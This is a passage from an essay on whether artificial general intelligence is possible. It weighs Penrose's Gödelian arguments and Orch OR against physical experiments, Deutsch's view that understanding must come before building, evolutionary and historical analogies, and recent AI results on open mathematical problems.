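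Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but he regarded their contradictions as mistakes. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would output every statement, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice that it conflicts with another. Penrose similarly argued that mathematicians err but can correct their errors against an ideal standard of proof, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. Both replies address the claim that we are inconsistent, but the critic needs only the weaker claim that we can't be certain we are consistent. Our readiness to correct errors when we find them doesn't give us that certainty, because there may be others we haven't found.

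In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose took account of this and drew the more careful conclusion that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find out what is true. A sound algorithm yields only truths. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepted this conclusion but saw no threat to AI in it, since our reasoning may follow a sound system whose soundness we can't establish.

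Penrose thought this unlikely. He argued that if we examined the system, we would recognise each of its axioms as true and each of its rules as valid, because nobody reasons by rules they find fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replied that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which would not consist of tidy axioms and rules. A mathematical method can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as a neural network, and no one could tell whether it was valid by looking at it. Today's AI systems, which do mathematics with billions of learned parameters, fit Chalmers's description much better than Penrose's.

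We also don't know which system we are, if we are one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which. Neuroscientists might one day find out which by studying brains, but Chalmers pointed out that this wouldn't help Penrose, because they would be using evidence from outside the system. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a system using new evidence to reach conclusions it couldn't have proved alone.

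Penrose's best remaining argument is that an algorithm capturing all of human mathematics would have to deal with questions beyond standard set theory, and our ancestors gained nothing from answering those. He found it more credible that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand. But selection could equally have favoured a general computational capacity to learn and reason, which people later applied to set theory. The evolutionary argument supports the non-computational capacity only if Gödel's theorem has already ruled out the computational one.

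### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to people. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F", must then be sound too, so G(F′) is true. I reached this conclusion by assuming that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything that can be proved from that assumption. F′ should therefore prove G(F′), but Gödel showed that it cannot. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any choice of F.

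Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones and complained that Penrose had buried it. He blamed the contradiction on the assumption that I know I am sound. The same problem arises with a sentence H that reads "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would notice that I did, and so I would also believe its negation. I am certain that I never contradict myself, so I conclude that I don't believe H. But that is what H states, so now I do believe it, and I have contradicted myself. This reasoning doesn't assume that I am a computer, so a mind that worked by non-computable physics would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency and could do basic arithmetic.

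Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only for a mind that judges every kind of sentence. He imagined one that judges only whether particular computations ever stop, and is always right. It can trust itself without contradiction because H is not a sentence about whether a computation stops, so it never has to judge H.

This shows that self-trust can be harmless, but it doesn't rescue the argument. The person in Penrose's argument has to reason about whether "I am F" is true and about what he or she could prove, and neither is a sentence about whether a computation stops. The logician Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or bring in assumptions that a defender of the computational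 view can reject. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* reports a proof that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, did construct a system with suitable notions of truth and provability, and proved Gödel's cautious either-or statement in it.

The logician Solomon Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion. He thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since working mathematicians rely on hunches and insight and do not search mechanically through possible proofs. His review of *Shadows*, *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, lists several technical mistakes, including the claim that a strong form of consistency, called ω-consistency, can be expressed as a statement that some computation never stops. Penrose conceded the point, and Feferman agreed that correcting such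 errors would not change the main case. But the Gödelian argument did not strengthen Feferman's own conviction. He noted, for instance, that logicians sometimes justify confidence in one system by reducing it to another they trust more, without the sweeping insight into mathematical truth that Penrose credits to mathematicians.

Even if an argument of this type succeeded, people might still be able to build AGI. The argument concerns what an ideal mathematician could prove with unlimited time and no uncorrected errors, but AGI only has to match real people, who have neither advantage. In 1961, Lucas accepted that engineers might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. He called the question that the machine couldn't answer "niggling, even trivial". Penrose recognised the gap between ideal and real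 mathematicians, and asked how beings that merely compute could even come close to a non-computable ideal. One answer is that a program can come closer by adopting stronger axioms, as mathematicians do. It will eventually reach a system that it has no good reason to trust, but nobody has shown that people wouldn't eventually reach one too.

### Quantum effects can still be computable

Penrose trusts his logical argument, so he looks for something in physics that no computer can reproduce. Standard quantum mechanics does not provide it. A quantum object can be in a superposition, which is a combination of several states, such as being in two different places. Until someone measures the object, this combination changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation, which a computer can solve as accurately as anyone wants. A measurement yields only one of the possible results, a change physicists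 call the collapse of the wave function. The theory gives the probability of each result, so a simulation can use a random number to choose one, as it can for the noise in neurons.

The calculation can be enormous. Describing *n* qubits, the memory elements of a quantum computer, can take 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 qubits, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. A classical program can save memory by recalculating the numbers instead of storing them, but then it takes far longer. Either way, the calculation ends after a finite number of steps, so a Turing machine can compute every function that Deutsch's universal quantum computer can.

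If brains were quantum computers, simulating one on ordinary chips might take longer than the age of the universe. Building AGI could then require quantum hardware in practice, at least for anyone copying the brain's method. But engineers already build small quantum computers using known physics. Penrose's proposal, by contrast, depends on an undiscovered physical law under which the outcome of a quantum collapse is neither random nor computable.

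### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Penrose looks for this law in gravity. According to Einstein, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two locations should curve them slightly differently in each. Penrose argues that time does not pass in a well-defined way across a superposition of two curvatures, so the superposition is unstable and collapses without any observer. He calls this objective reduction.

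The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same estimate of the collapse time by another route. It is

τ = ħ/*E*, where *E* = (*G*/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r**′) / |**r** − **r**′| d³*r* d³*r*′.

Here δρ is the difference in mass density between the two alternatives, and *G* and ħ are again the gravitational and reduced Planck constants. *E* is an energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. For an electron in two places, *E* is so small that the superposition would last almost indefinitely, while a visible object's superposition would collapse almost at once.

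Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes that stiffen neurons and most other cells and serve as tracks for transporting materials. They are made of the protein tubulin, which can take more than one shape. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes, which spreads through microtubules in thousands of neurons. As it spreads, *E* grows and τ shortens. After time τ, the superposition collapses into one pattern of shapes across all the tubulins. The new pattern changes the strengths of many synapses at once, perhaps through the protein scaffolding inside the spines on which many synapses sit. Each collapse is also supposed to produce a moment of conscious experience.

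The theory requires a very large and well-protected superposition. For it to collapse after 25 milliseconds, in time with a common brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, *E* must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Hameroff and Penrose estimated in 1996 that this would take about 20 billion tubulins, all kept free of outside disturbance until the collapse.

Penrose located the non-computable step in which pattern results from collapse, not in the exact timing. This is the least developed part of the theory. He called his reasons for expecting a non-computable law far from conclusive and acknowledged that nobody had found such a law. Diósi's version makes the outcome purely random, which would leave the brain as easy to simulate as other noisy systems. Gravity could therefore cause collapse in microtubules exactly when the theory predicts, and thought might still be computable.

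It is also hard to see what experiment could detect non-computability, because any finite list of results is compatible with some program, such as one that just prints the list. Penrose agreed that no direct test is possible and compared the case to determinism. Physicists called the world deterministic because Newton's theory is deterministic and had passed many other tests. They could call it non-computable on similar grounds once they had a well-tested non-computable theory.

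Orch OR also explains less about consciousness than its prominence suggests. Chalmers observed that anyone puzzled about why computation would produce experience should be equally puzzled about why quantum gravity in microtubules would.

### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

Superpositions are fragile. Suppose a protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and a water molecule bounces off it differently depending on the shape. The molecule's motion then carries a record of the shape, and the two alternatives can no longer interfere with each other. Physicists call this loss decoherence. In laboratories they delay it with extreme cold, high vacuum and shielding, but the inside of a neuron is warm, wet and full of electrically charged atoms.

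In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum superpositions would survive in the brain. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule. These superpositions would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, with the microtubule at the longer end. The processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the fastest of them takes ten billion times longer than the longest-lived superposition. Tegmark concluded that we should treat the parts of the brain involved in thinking as a classical system.

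Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a theory nobody held. In Orch OR, the superposed states are two shapes of the same protein, and these are much closer together than the two positions of the travelling disturbance in Tegmark's analysis. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They then argued that a layer of charged atoms around the microtubule, together with the ordered water and gel nearby, might shield it and make the superposition last a thousand times longer. That would be 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is what the theory needs.

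The correction to Tegmark's model is fair, but without the shielding, the calculated lifetime of a superposition is still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. According to the reply, Tegmark's formula also rests on assumptions that break down at these longer times. If so, the formula can't show whether superpositions survive, and the question has to be settled by measurement. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper critical of both sides, identified a mistake in the reply about the temperature range in which the calculation applies. It also considered replacing gravitational collapse with ordinary decoherence. That would make the theory easier to square with conditions in a cell, but it would give up the non-computable law, because standard quantum mechanics already covers decoherence.

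The superposition must also extend across the synapses from one neuron to the next. When the vision scientist Stanley Klein raised this difficulty, Penrose agreed that it was a fundamental problem for the theory.

These calculations concern quantum effects in the brain, so they do not affect whether the Gödelian argument is sound. If it were sound, Tegmark's result would mean that Penrose and Hameroff were wrong about where the non-computable process occurs.

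### The search for collapse underground

Physicists have tested gravitational collapse without using brains. In Diósi's version, the random process that causes collapse constantly jostles every particle. Jostled charged particles give off radiation, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays. The amount of radiation depends on *R*₀, the distance over which the theory smears out each particle's mass. Without some smearing, *E* would be infinite and everything would collapse instantly. A smaller *R*₀ means faster collapse and much more radiation.

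*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for this radiation at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. The team recorded for about 62 days with a germanium detector shielded by copper and lead. In the energy range they analysed, they counted 576 events, against 506 expected from known radioactivity. Penrose suggested that *R*₀ should equal the distance over which a nucleus in the crystal spreads out, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. With that value, the team's formula for its apparatus predicts roughly 140,000 events. The team concluded that *R*₀ must be at least eleven times larger, which excludes the version of the theory that combines Diósi's jostling with Penrose's value.

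Later experiments have raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, converted the results to a common scale:

| Experiment | Material and exposure | *R*₀ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, about 62 days | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Germanium, 37.5 kg-years | about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
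| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

Several of these researchers, including Diósi, had worked on the Gran Sasso experiment and objected to later claims that it had disproved gravitational collapse. The conclusions from all three experiments depend on assuming Diósi's mechanism, with jostling that is equally strong at all relevant frequencies. Penrose never proposed a mechanism, and his estimate of the collapse time does not by itself imply any radiation. Testing that estimate would require putting a fairly massive object, such as a tiny mirror, into a superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and three other physicists proposed such an experiment, but isolating the mirror well enough remains very difficult.

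The underground results count against only the simplest form of Orch OR. In 2022 a group that included Diósi and Curceanu applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR and concluded that versions based on the simplest collapse mechanism are highly implausible. Detecting the glow would not have confirmed Penrose's view of the mind either, because it would have supported a random, and therefore computable, form of collapse in a block of germanium.

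### Anaesthetised rats and glowing proteins

Hameroff has long suspected that anaesthetics work by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise. Michael Wiest and his colleagues at Wellesley College tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, published in 2024. They injected rats with either epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules, or an inactive liquid, and then gave them air containing 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic. Rats given the drug took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright when placed on their backs, a large difference by the usual statistical standard.

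The experiment is evidence that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane causes unconsciousness, but it doesn't show that quantum effects are involved. Microtubules carry supplies along neurons and help hold receptors in place, so a drug that stabilises them could, through ordinary chemistry, change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic. Wiest favours the quantum explanation, but the experiment didn't measure a superposition or test whether the rats' brains did anything a computer couldn't.

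The other line of work does concern quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and their colleagues predicted that the regular arrangement of tryptophans in a microtubule would make them emit light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. They found that separate tubulins in solution re-emitted about 11% of the ultraviolet light they absorbed, while assembled microtubules re-emitted about 18%. The increase fits the prediction, so at least one collective quantum effect may survive in a warm protein structure.

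But excitations of this kind last for nanoseconds at most, millions of times less than the 25 milliseconds in Orch OR, and they involve electrons excited by light instead of whole proteins in two shapes at once. The researchers measured purified protein, so their results don't show whether neurons use the effect or whether it contributes to consciousness. They also predicted the effect by running standard quantum equations on an ordinary computer, so it is computable.

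## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

If Penrose is wrong, some program for AGI exists, but Deutsch thinks nobody will find it until someone explains how minds create new ideas. In his 2012 essay "Creative blocks", he wrote that developing AGI is wholly a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology. If he is right, larger models and better brain maps will not help anyone develop AGI.

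### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch's argument has four steps:

1. People differ from other animals, and from every existing program, because they can create new explanations.
2. Nobody can derive an explanation from observations. People guess explanations and then look for mistakes in them.
3. Nobody knows how a program could do this.
4. Programmers cannot produce an ability, by writing code or by training, until they know what the ability is.

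The second step comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who rejected the idea that scientists extract theories from data. Observations can show that a theory is false, but someone has to think of the theory first. By 1900 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. With more measurements they could have determined the drift more precisely, but the measurements would not have contained the idea that mass curves space and time. Einstein had to come up with that idea before he could check it against the drift.

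In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch made the same complaint about Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting beliefs to evidence. The rule is

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*e*),

where *h* is a hypothesis and *e* the evidence. It raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the evidence and lowers the rest. But *h* must already be on the list, so the rule can choose between Newton and Einstein only after Einstein has written his theory down.

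Someone who expects training to produce AGI can accept all this. An LLM can generate thousands of different answers to a question by sampling at random from its predictions, and a second program can reject the ones that fail a check. That is at least a crude form of guessing and criticism. Deutsch can fairly ask whether the guesses are any good, but that question is about how well the method works, and experiments can answer it. The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which does not come from Popper. His account of how knowledge grows leaves open whether engineers could build something that creates knowledge before they understand why it works.

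### Why Deutsch distrusts tests

Engineers usually choose a measurable target and improve a program until it meets the target. Deutsch argued in 2019 that anyone trying to build an AGI will have to give up this method, because nobody can write down the correct output for a program that chooses its own goals. Chess engines have improved because their makers confined them ever more narrowly to the moves most likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a different game.

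Deutsch also doubted that conversation with human judges could steer a program towards thinking. That would work only if a program that fools the judge for longer is closer to being a person, and he saw no reason to expect this. A test of disobedience would be absurd, since refusing to take it might count as passing. He agreed with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one, but thought that recognising a finished AGI would not help anyone make one.

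In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) raised a related objection to a commentary in *Nature*, which had concluded from the breadth and depth of what LLMs do that AGI is already here. Salvaggio argued that engineers design LLMs to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as proof of thought is circular. This is a good reason to distrust tests that resemble the training. It matters less for a problem that nobody has solved, because developers cannot train a model on an answer that does not exist.

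In the conversation that Walker published, Deutsch pointed out that nobody in 1900 would have looked to uranium for electricity, so a machine built that year to be incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker agreed that a creative machine needs unrestricted knowledge but asked why it needs unrestricted goals. Deutsch answered that the machine must choose between lines of research, such as steam or solar energy, and will get stuck unless it can revise the values behind those choices. That seems right about intermediate goals, but plenty of chemists have spent a career working creatively on a problem their employer chose.

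A more serious gap in the argument is that a fixed target during training does not have to become a fixed goal in the trained system. Natural selection had one criterion, leaving descendants, but it produced people who take vows of celibacy. It is uncertain whether training can also produce systems with goals that differ from its target, but Deutsch's point about chess engines does not rule it out.

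### Has Deutsch changed his mind?

Deutsch thinks highly of LLMs as tools. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode from September 2025, he guessed that they had doubled his writing speed, and said they were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of AGI. The summary of an earlier talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, contains the same contrast. He had also told Pinker that he didn't think ChatGPT was creative. When Pinker brought up a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can display a number nobody has seen before.

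Sana's hosts asked what a sign of AGI would look like. Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. The theory would explain why any program with a certain property would have general intelligence. He wanted to see that theory more than he wanted to see an AGI.

Yet Deutsch also accepted that a machine could convince him. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates his conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* reports that Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a quantum theory of gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. The story would have to include why the model picked that problem, and Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing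 evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks we recognize general intelligence in people the same way, from their histories of choosing what to care about.

He had already said in 2019 that we would recognise an AGI, so this is less of a retreat than it may appear. It still matters for the argument, because GPT-8 could presumably pass Altman's test before anyone had published the theory Deutsch is waiting for, which would make the fourth step false. Deutsch has not changed his view on whether LLMs are a route to AGI. In a February 2026 interview on *What The Bot with Reuben Adams*, he discussed his belief that AGIs will be no more dangerous than people. All these statements predate GPT-6 Astra.

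### Evolution understood nothing

Organisms copy their genes with occasional errors, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. This process, evolution by natural selection, produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works. So understanding is not logically necessary for building a mind.

Deutsch does not really dispute this. In 2019 he considered evolving AGIs from a population of "ape-type AIs" in a virtual environment, and objected that succeeding would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering along the way. This moral objection doesn't show that the experiment would fail. He also thought that such a population might end up in a static culture. On his account, our ancestors evolved creativity because it let them copy complicated behaviour, such as making a fire, by guessing what each action was for. They then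 used it to preserve their customs, and invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. Researchers watching a simulated population for signs of progress might therefore miss the moment when it began to think.

Chalmers and others go further, arguing that if a blind process like evolution could produce intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to as well, and fairly soon. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how likely it was to do so. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had happened, and would look back on an unbroken series of successes.

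Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this bias. Octopuses and crows became clever independently of our ancestors, and we would exist even if they hadn't. This suggests that a fairly clever animal is not very unlikely to evolve, at least once nervous systems exist. We can infer less from it about the ability Deutsch cares about. He credits *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals with that ability, but they were our close relatives, so as far as we know it arose in only one lineage.

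Timing provides some further evidence. Suppose evolution had to complete *n* very unlikely steps within a window of length *T*, and each would normally take far longer than *T*. On planets where all of them happen in time, they fall at random points in the window, and the chance that a given step follows the previous one within a short time *t* is about *nt*/*T*. Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and apes appeared roughly 25 million years ago. If there were five such steps and the change from apes to people was one of them, the chance of it happening that quickly would be about 2%. So that change was probably not one of the very unlikely steps. The model is crude, but it bears on the transition Deutsch considers decisive.

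Even if evolution would reliably produce general intelligence again, simulating it would take an enormous amount of computation. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and with up to a million neurons each, they have something like 10²⁵ neurons in total. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, simulating them for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. Colossus, with its 100,000 chips, would need 10¹⁷ years, or seven million times the age of the universe. Ajeya Cotra assumed smaller brains in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy and got about 10⁴¹ operations, which is still about 10¹⁶ times the computation used to train GPT-4.

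Starting from ape-type AIs, as Deutsch imagined, would take much less computing. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, Colossus could run 100,000 ape-sized or human-sized brains at their natural speed, so repeating the seven million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take about seven million years. These figures don't include the computing needed to simulate the world the animals would live in.

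Building intelligence doesn't require repeating evolution faithfully. Natural selection could act only as fast as animals matured, and much of it shaped immune systems and digestion. Each animal's success or failure also gave very little information about which genetic changes would help. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a useful direction of change for billions of parameters at once. The resources evolution used are therefore a poor guide to the resources training needs, though they do show that relying on blind luck is impractical.

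### Engines, wings and reactors

Many machines worked before anyone could explain them, and the steam engine is the usual example. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, although it turned less than 1% of the heat from its coal into work. In the 1760s James Watt, while repairing a model of one, found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it on each stroke. He added a separate chamber for condensing the steam, which cut the fuel needed by more than half.

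No one had worked out what limits any such engine until the French engineer Sadi Carnot did in 1824. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat it can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold parts, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is about 19%. Carnot's reasoning about this limit was correct even though he believed that heat was an indestructible fluid. Physicists corrected that mistake around 1850, almost 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

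So practice can precede theory by more than a century. But Newcomen had some science to build on. His engine used atmospheric pressure, which scientists had discovered in the previous century, to push a piston into a partial vacuum. The later theory was also valuable, because engineers learned from it to aim for higher temperatures. Rudolf Diesel designed his engine in the 1890s by trying to approach Carnot's ideal.

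With flight, the gap between practice and theory was shorter. The Wright brothers built their first gliders using published figures for lift, and the gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less of it than they expected. The formula they used was

*L* = *k* *S* *V*² *C*,

where *L* is lift, *S* the area of the wing, *V* the speed of the air and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of *k*, in the units of the time, was 0.005. The Wrights concluded from their own measurements that it was about 0.0033, so everyone using the old figure had been overestimating lift by half. In the autumn of 1901 they also built a small wind tunnel, in which they compared dozens of model wings and found that long, narrow ones worked better. They used these results to design the glider of 1902 and the powered aircraft of 1903, and treated its propellers as wings that rotate.

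At about the same time, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working out mathematically how the flow of air around a wing produces lift. The Wrights did without this theory. They had to measure how much lift a given wing would produce, but they did not need a deep explanation of why. Deutsch, however, thinks that measurement is of no use in building AGI.

The history of nuclear reactors supports Deutsch's position. Physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor four years later. The team needed exceptionally pure graphite and uranium, arranged in a calculated pattern in a pile above a certain size. A smaller or less pure pile would have had no effect that an uninformed builder could notice, so nobody was going to invent a reactor by tinkering. Yet a natural reactor had formed in what is now Gabon nearly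 two billion years earlier, when groundwater seeped into a rich deposit of uranium. People needed the theory in practice, though it was not logically necessary.

Whether something can be built before it is understood depends on whether a bad version is any use. A poor steam engine still pumps some water, and a poor wing gives some lift, so their builders could tell when they were improving. A failed reactor gives no hint of what to change. If intelligence is like an engine, developers can keep improving systems that are partly intelligent. If the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, as Deutsch believes, improving other abilities may bring developers no closer to general intelligence. So far LLMs have improved gradually, as engines did, with each generation doing more of what people do than the one before. Deutsch can answer that none of this is the ability he means, but that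 answer gets weaker as LLMs do more of the other things that only people could do.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton suggested that understanding can even get in the way. He found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while. Then simpler methods overtook these programs by using more computing power to search through many possibilities or to learn from data. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed many researchers who had tried to capture how people think about chess.

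Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, so people should stop trying to program them in and should instead build only methods that let a machine discover them. This counts against writing down a theory of human thought and turning it into code. But somebody still has to invent the methods, and Sutton did not claim that the best ones already exist. His four examples also have clear measures of success, such as winning a game or transcribing speech correctly, so Deutsch could accept the lesson for all four and still deny that it extends to thinking.

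People often cite Sutton's bitter lesson in support of LLMs, but Patel reports in *Richard Sutton* that Sutton regards them as a dead end. In Patel's strongest version of Sutton's case, LLMs can't learn on the job and scaling won't change that, so developers will need a new architecture, which would also remove the need for a special training phase. Sutton also sees LLMs as another way of putting human knowledge into a machine, because they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote.

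In a speech reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton said that a network gets most of its variation from the random numbers it starts with, and can become rigid as it trains. He wants a system that keeps producing new possibilities, evaluates them and retains what works. This closely resembles conjecture and criticism. But Sutton has spent his career on reinforcement learning, and Deutsch thinks that a stream of external rewards would be "poison" to an AGI. They agree that LLMs lack an open-ended process of trial and error, but disagree about whether engineers can build one around a reward function. If Sutton is right, the missing discovery could come from ordinary machine-learning research.

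### Could people read the brain's algorithm?

Deutsch argues that the missing idea should be fairly easy to state. He holds that people can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. From this he concluded in 2012 that perhaps a single idea stands between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

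The genetic difference is small. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, along with several million insertions and deletions, and most of these changes probably have no effect on thinking. But they are edits to a program that was already very complicated, and a short edit can be impossible to understand without the rest of the program. The edits may also contain no new idea. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes that make a brain grow for longer could have a large effect. That would support Amodei's view more than Deutsch's.

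Deutsch assumes that people could work out the algorithm in the human genome. Azerbayev calls this the legibility hypothesis, and his characters Gottfried and Edmund disagree about it. Gottfried points out that one programmer wrote the first Python interpreter. If one person can write a megabyte of intricate code, he argues, the world's AI researchers should be able to decipher a two-gigabyte genome, only a little of which concerns intelligence. Edmund replies that the interpreter shows only how complicated a program people can write. He thinks we should ask how likely they would be to understand a program picked at random from those of similar complexity.

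Edmund has some experimental support. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure a chip to tell a high tone from a low one. After several thousand generations, the evolved circuit could do this with about a third of the 100 logic cells available. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular chip, which no human designer would have used. If a few dozen cells can be this hard to understand, Gottfried's estimate of 95% looks much too high for a brain.

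On the other hand, a brain has to grow from a compressed set of instructions and cope with injury and variation, which may have favoured rules simple enough to describe. The Python comparison and Thompson's chip can't settle which is more typical. But anyone who thinks AGI has to wait for a theory of human intelligence is assuming either that the legibility hypothesis is true or that someone can find an equivalent theory independently. If both assumptions are false, training may be the only way to build AGI.

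### AI and unsolved mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from machines, because experts can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. Open problems are more revealing than benchmarks. AI systems had solved every problem in the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, but the people who set those problems already knew the answers.

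The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Number 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. The question was whether the sum of 1/(*a* ln *a*) over all members *a* of such a set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved the sixty-year-old problem with ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it.

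The claims grew much larger on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. A successful check is strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is new or interesting. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the collection, so it would be rash to treat all 722 manuscripts as discoveries.

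Price's case is smaller but more secure, and it still poses a problem for Deutsch's followers. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on his ideas, states flatly that LLMs remix their training data and do not originate explanatory theories. Mathematicians had been looking for a solution to problem 1196 for decades, so the training data did not already contain one. The model's proof no doubt combined things that mathematicians already knew, but so do most human proofs. Anyone who calls it a remix should provide a test that human proofs would pass and this one would fail.

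Someone who agrees with Deutsch could still deny that the model was thinking. Erdős posed the problem, and Price chose it. The rules of proof, like checkmate in chess, define success before the search begins, so a machine might excel at proofs through the kind of search that Deutsch has always been willing to call AI. No such rules define success in explaining why species change, as Darwin did, or in deciding that a puzzle about light deserves ten years' work, as Einstein did. Both men did more than solve problems that other people had set. A proof can also establish that something is true without giving a new explanation of why the world is as it is.

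These differences remain despite the mathematical results, but they concern what today's systems have done so far. Deutsch's argument requires the stronger claim that, without a theory, training can never produce what is still missing. Nobody had a theory of how to find the proof for problem 1196 when they trained the model that found it. Altman's test would extend the challenge to physics, where the model would also have to choose its own problem and would have no proof checker to confirm its answer.

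## Is there a proof that learning from data cannot reach human-level intelligence?

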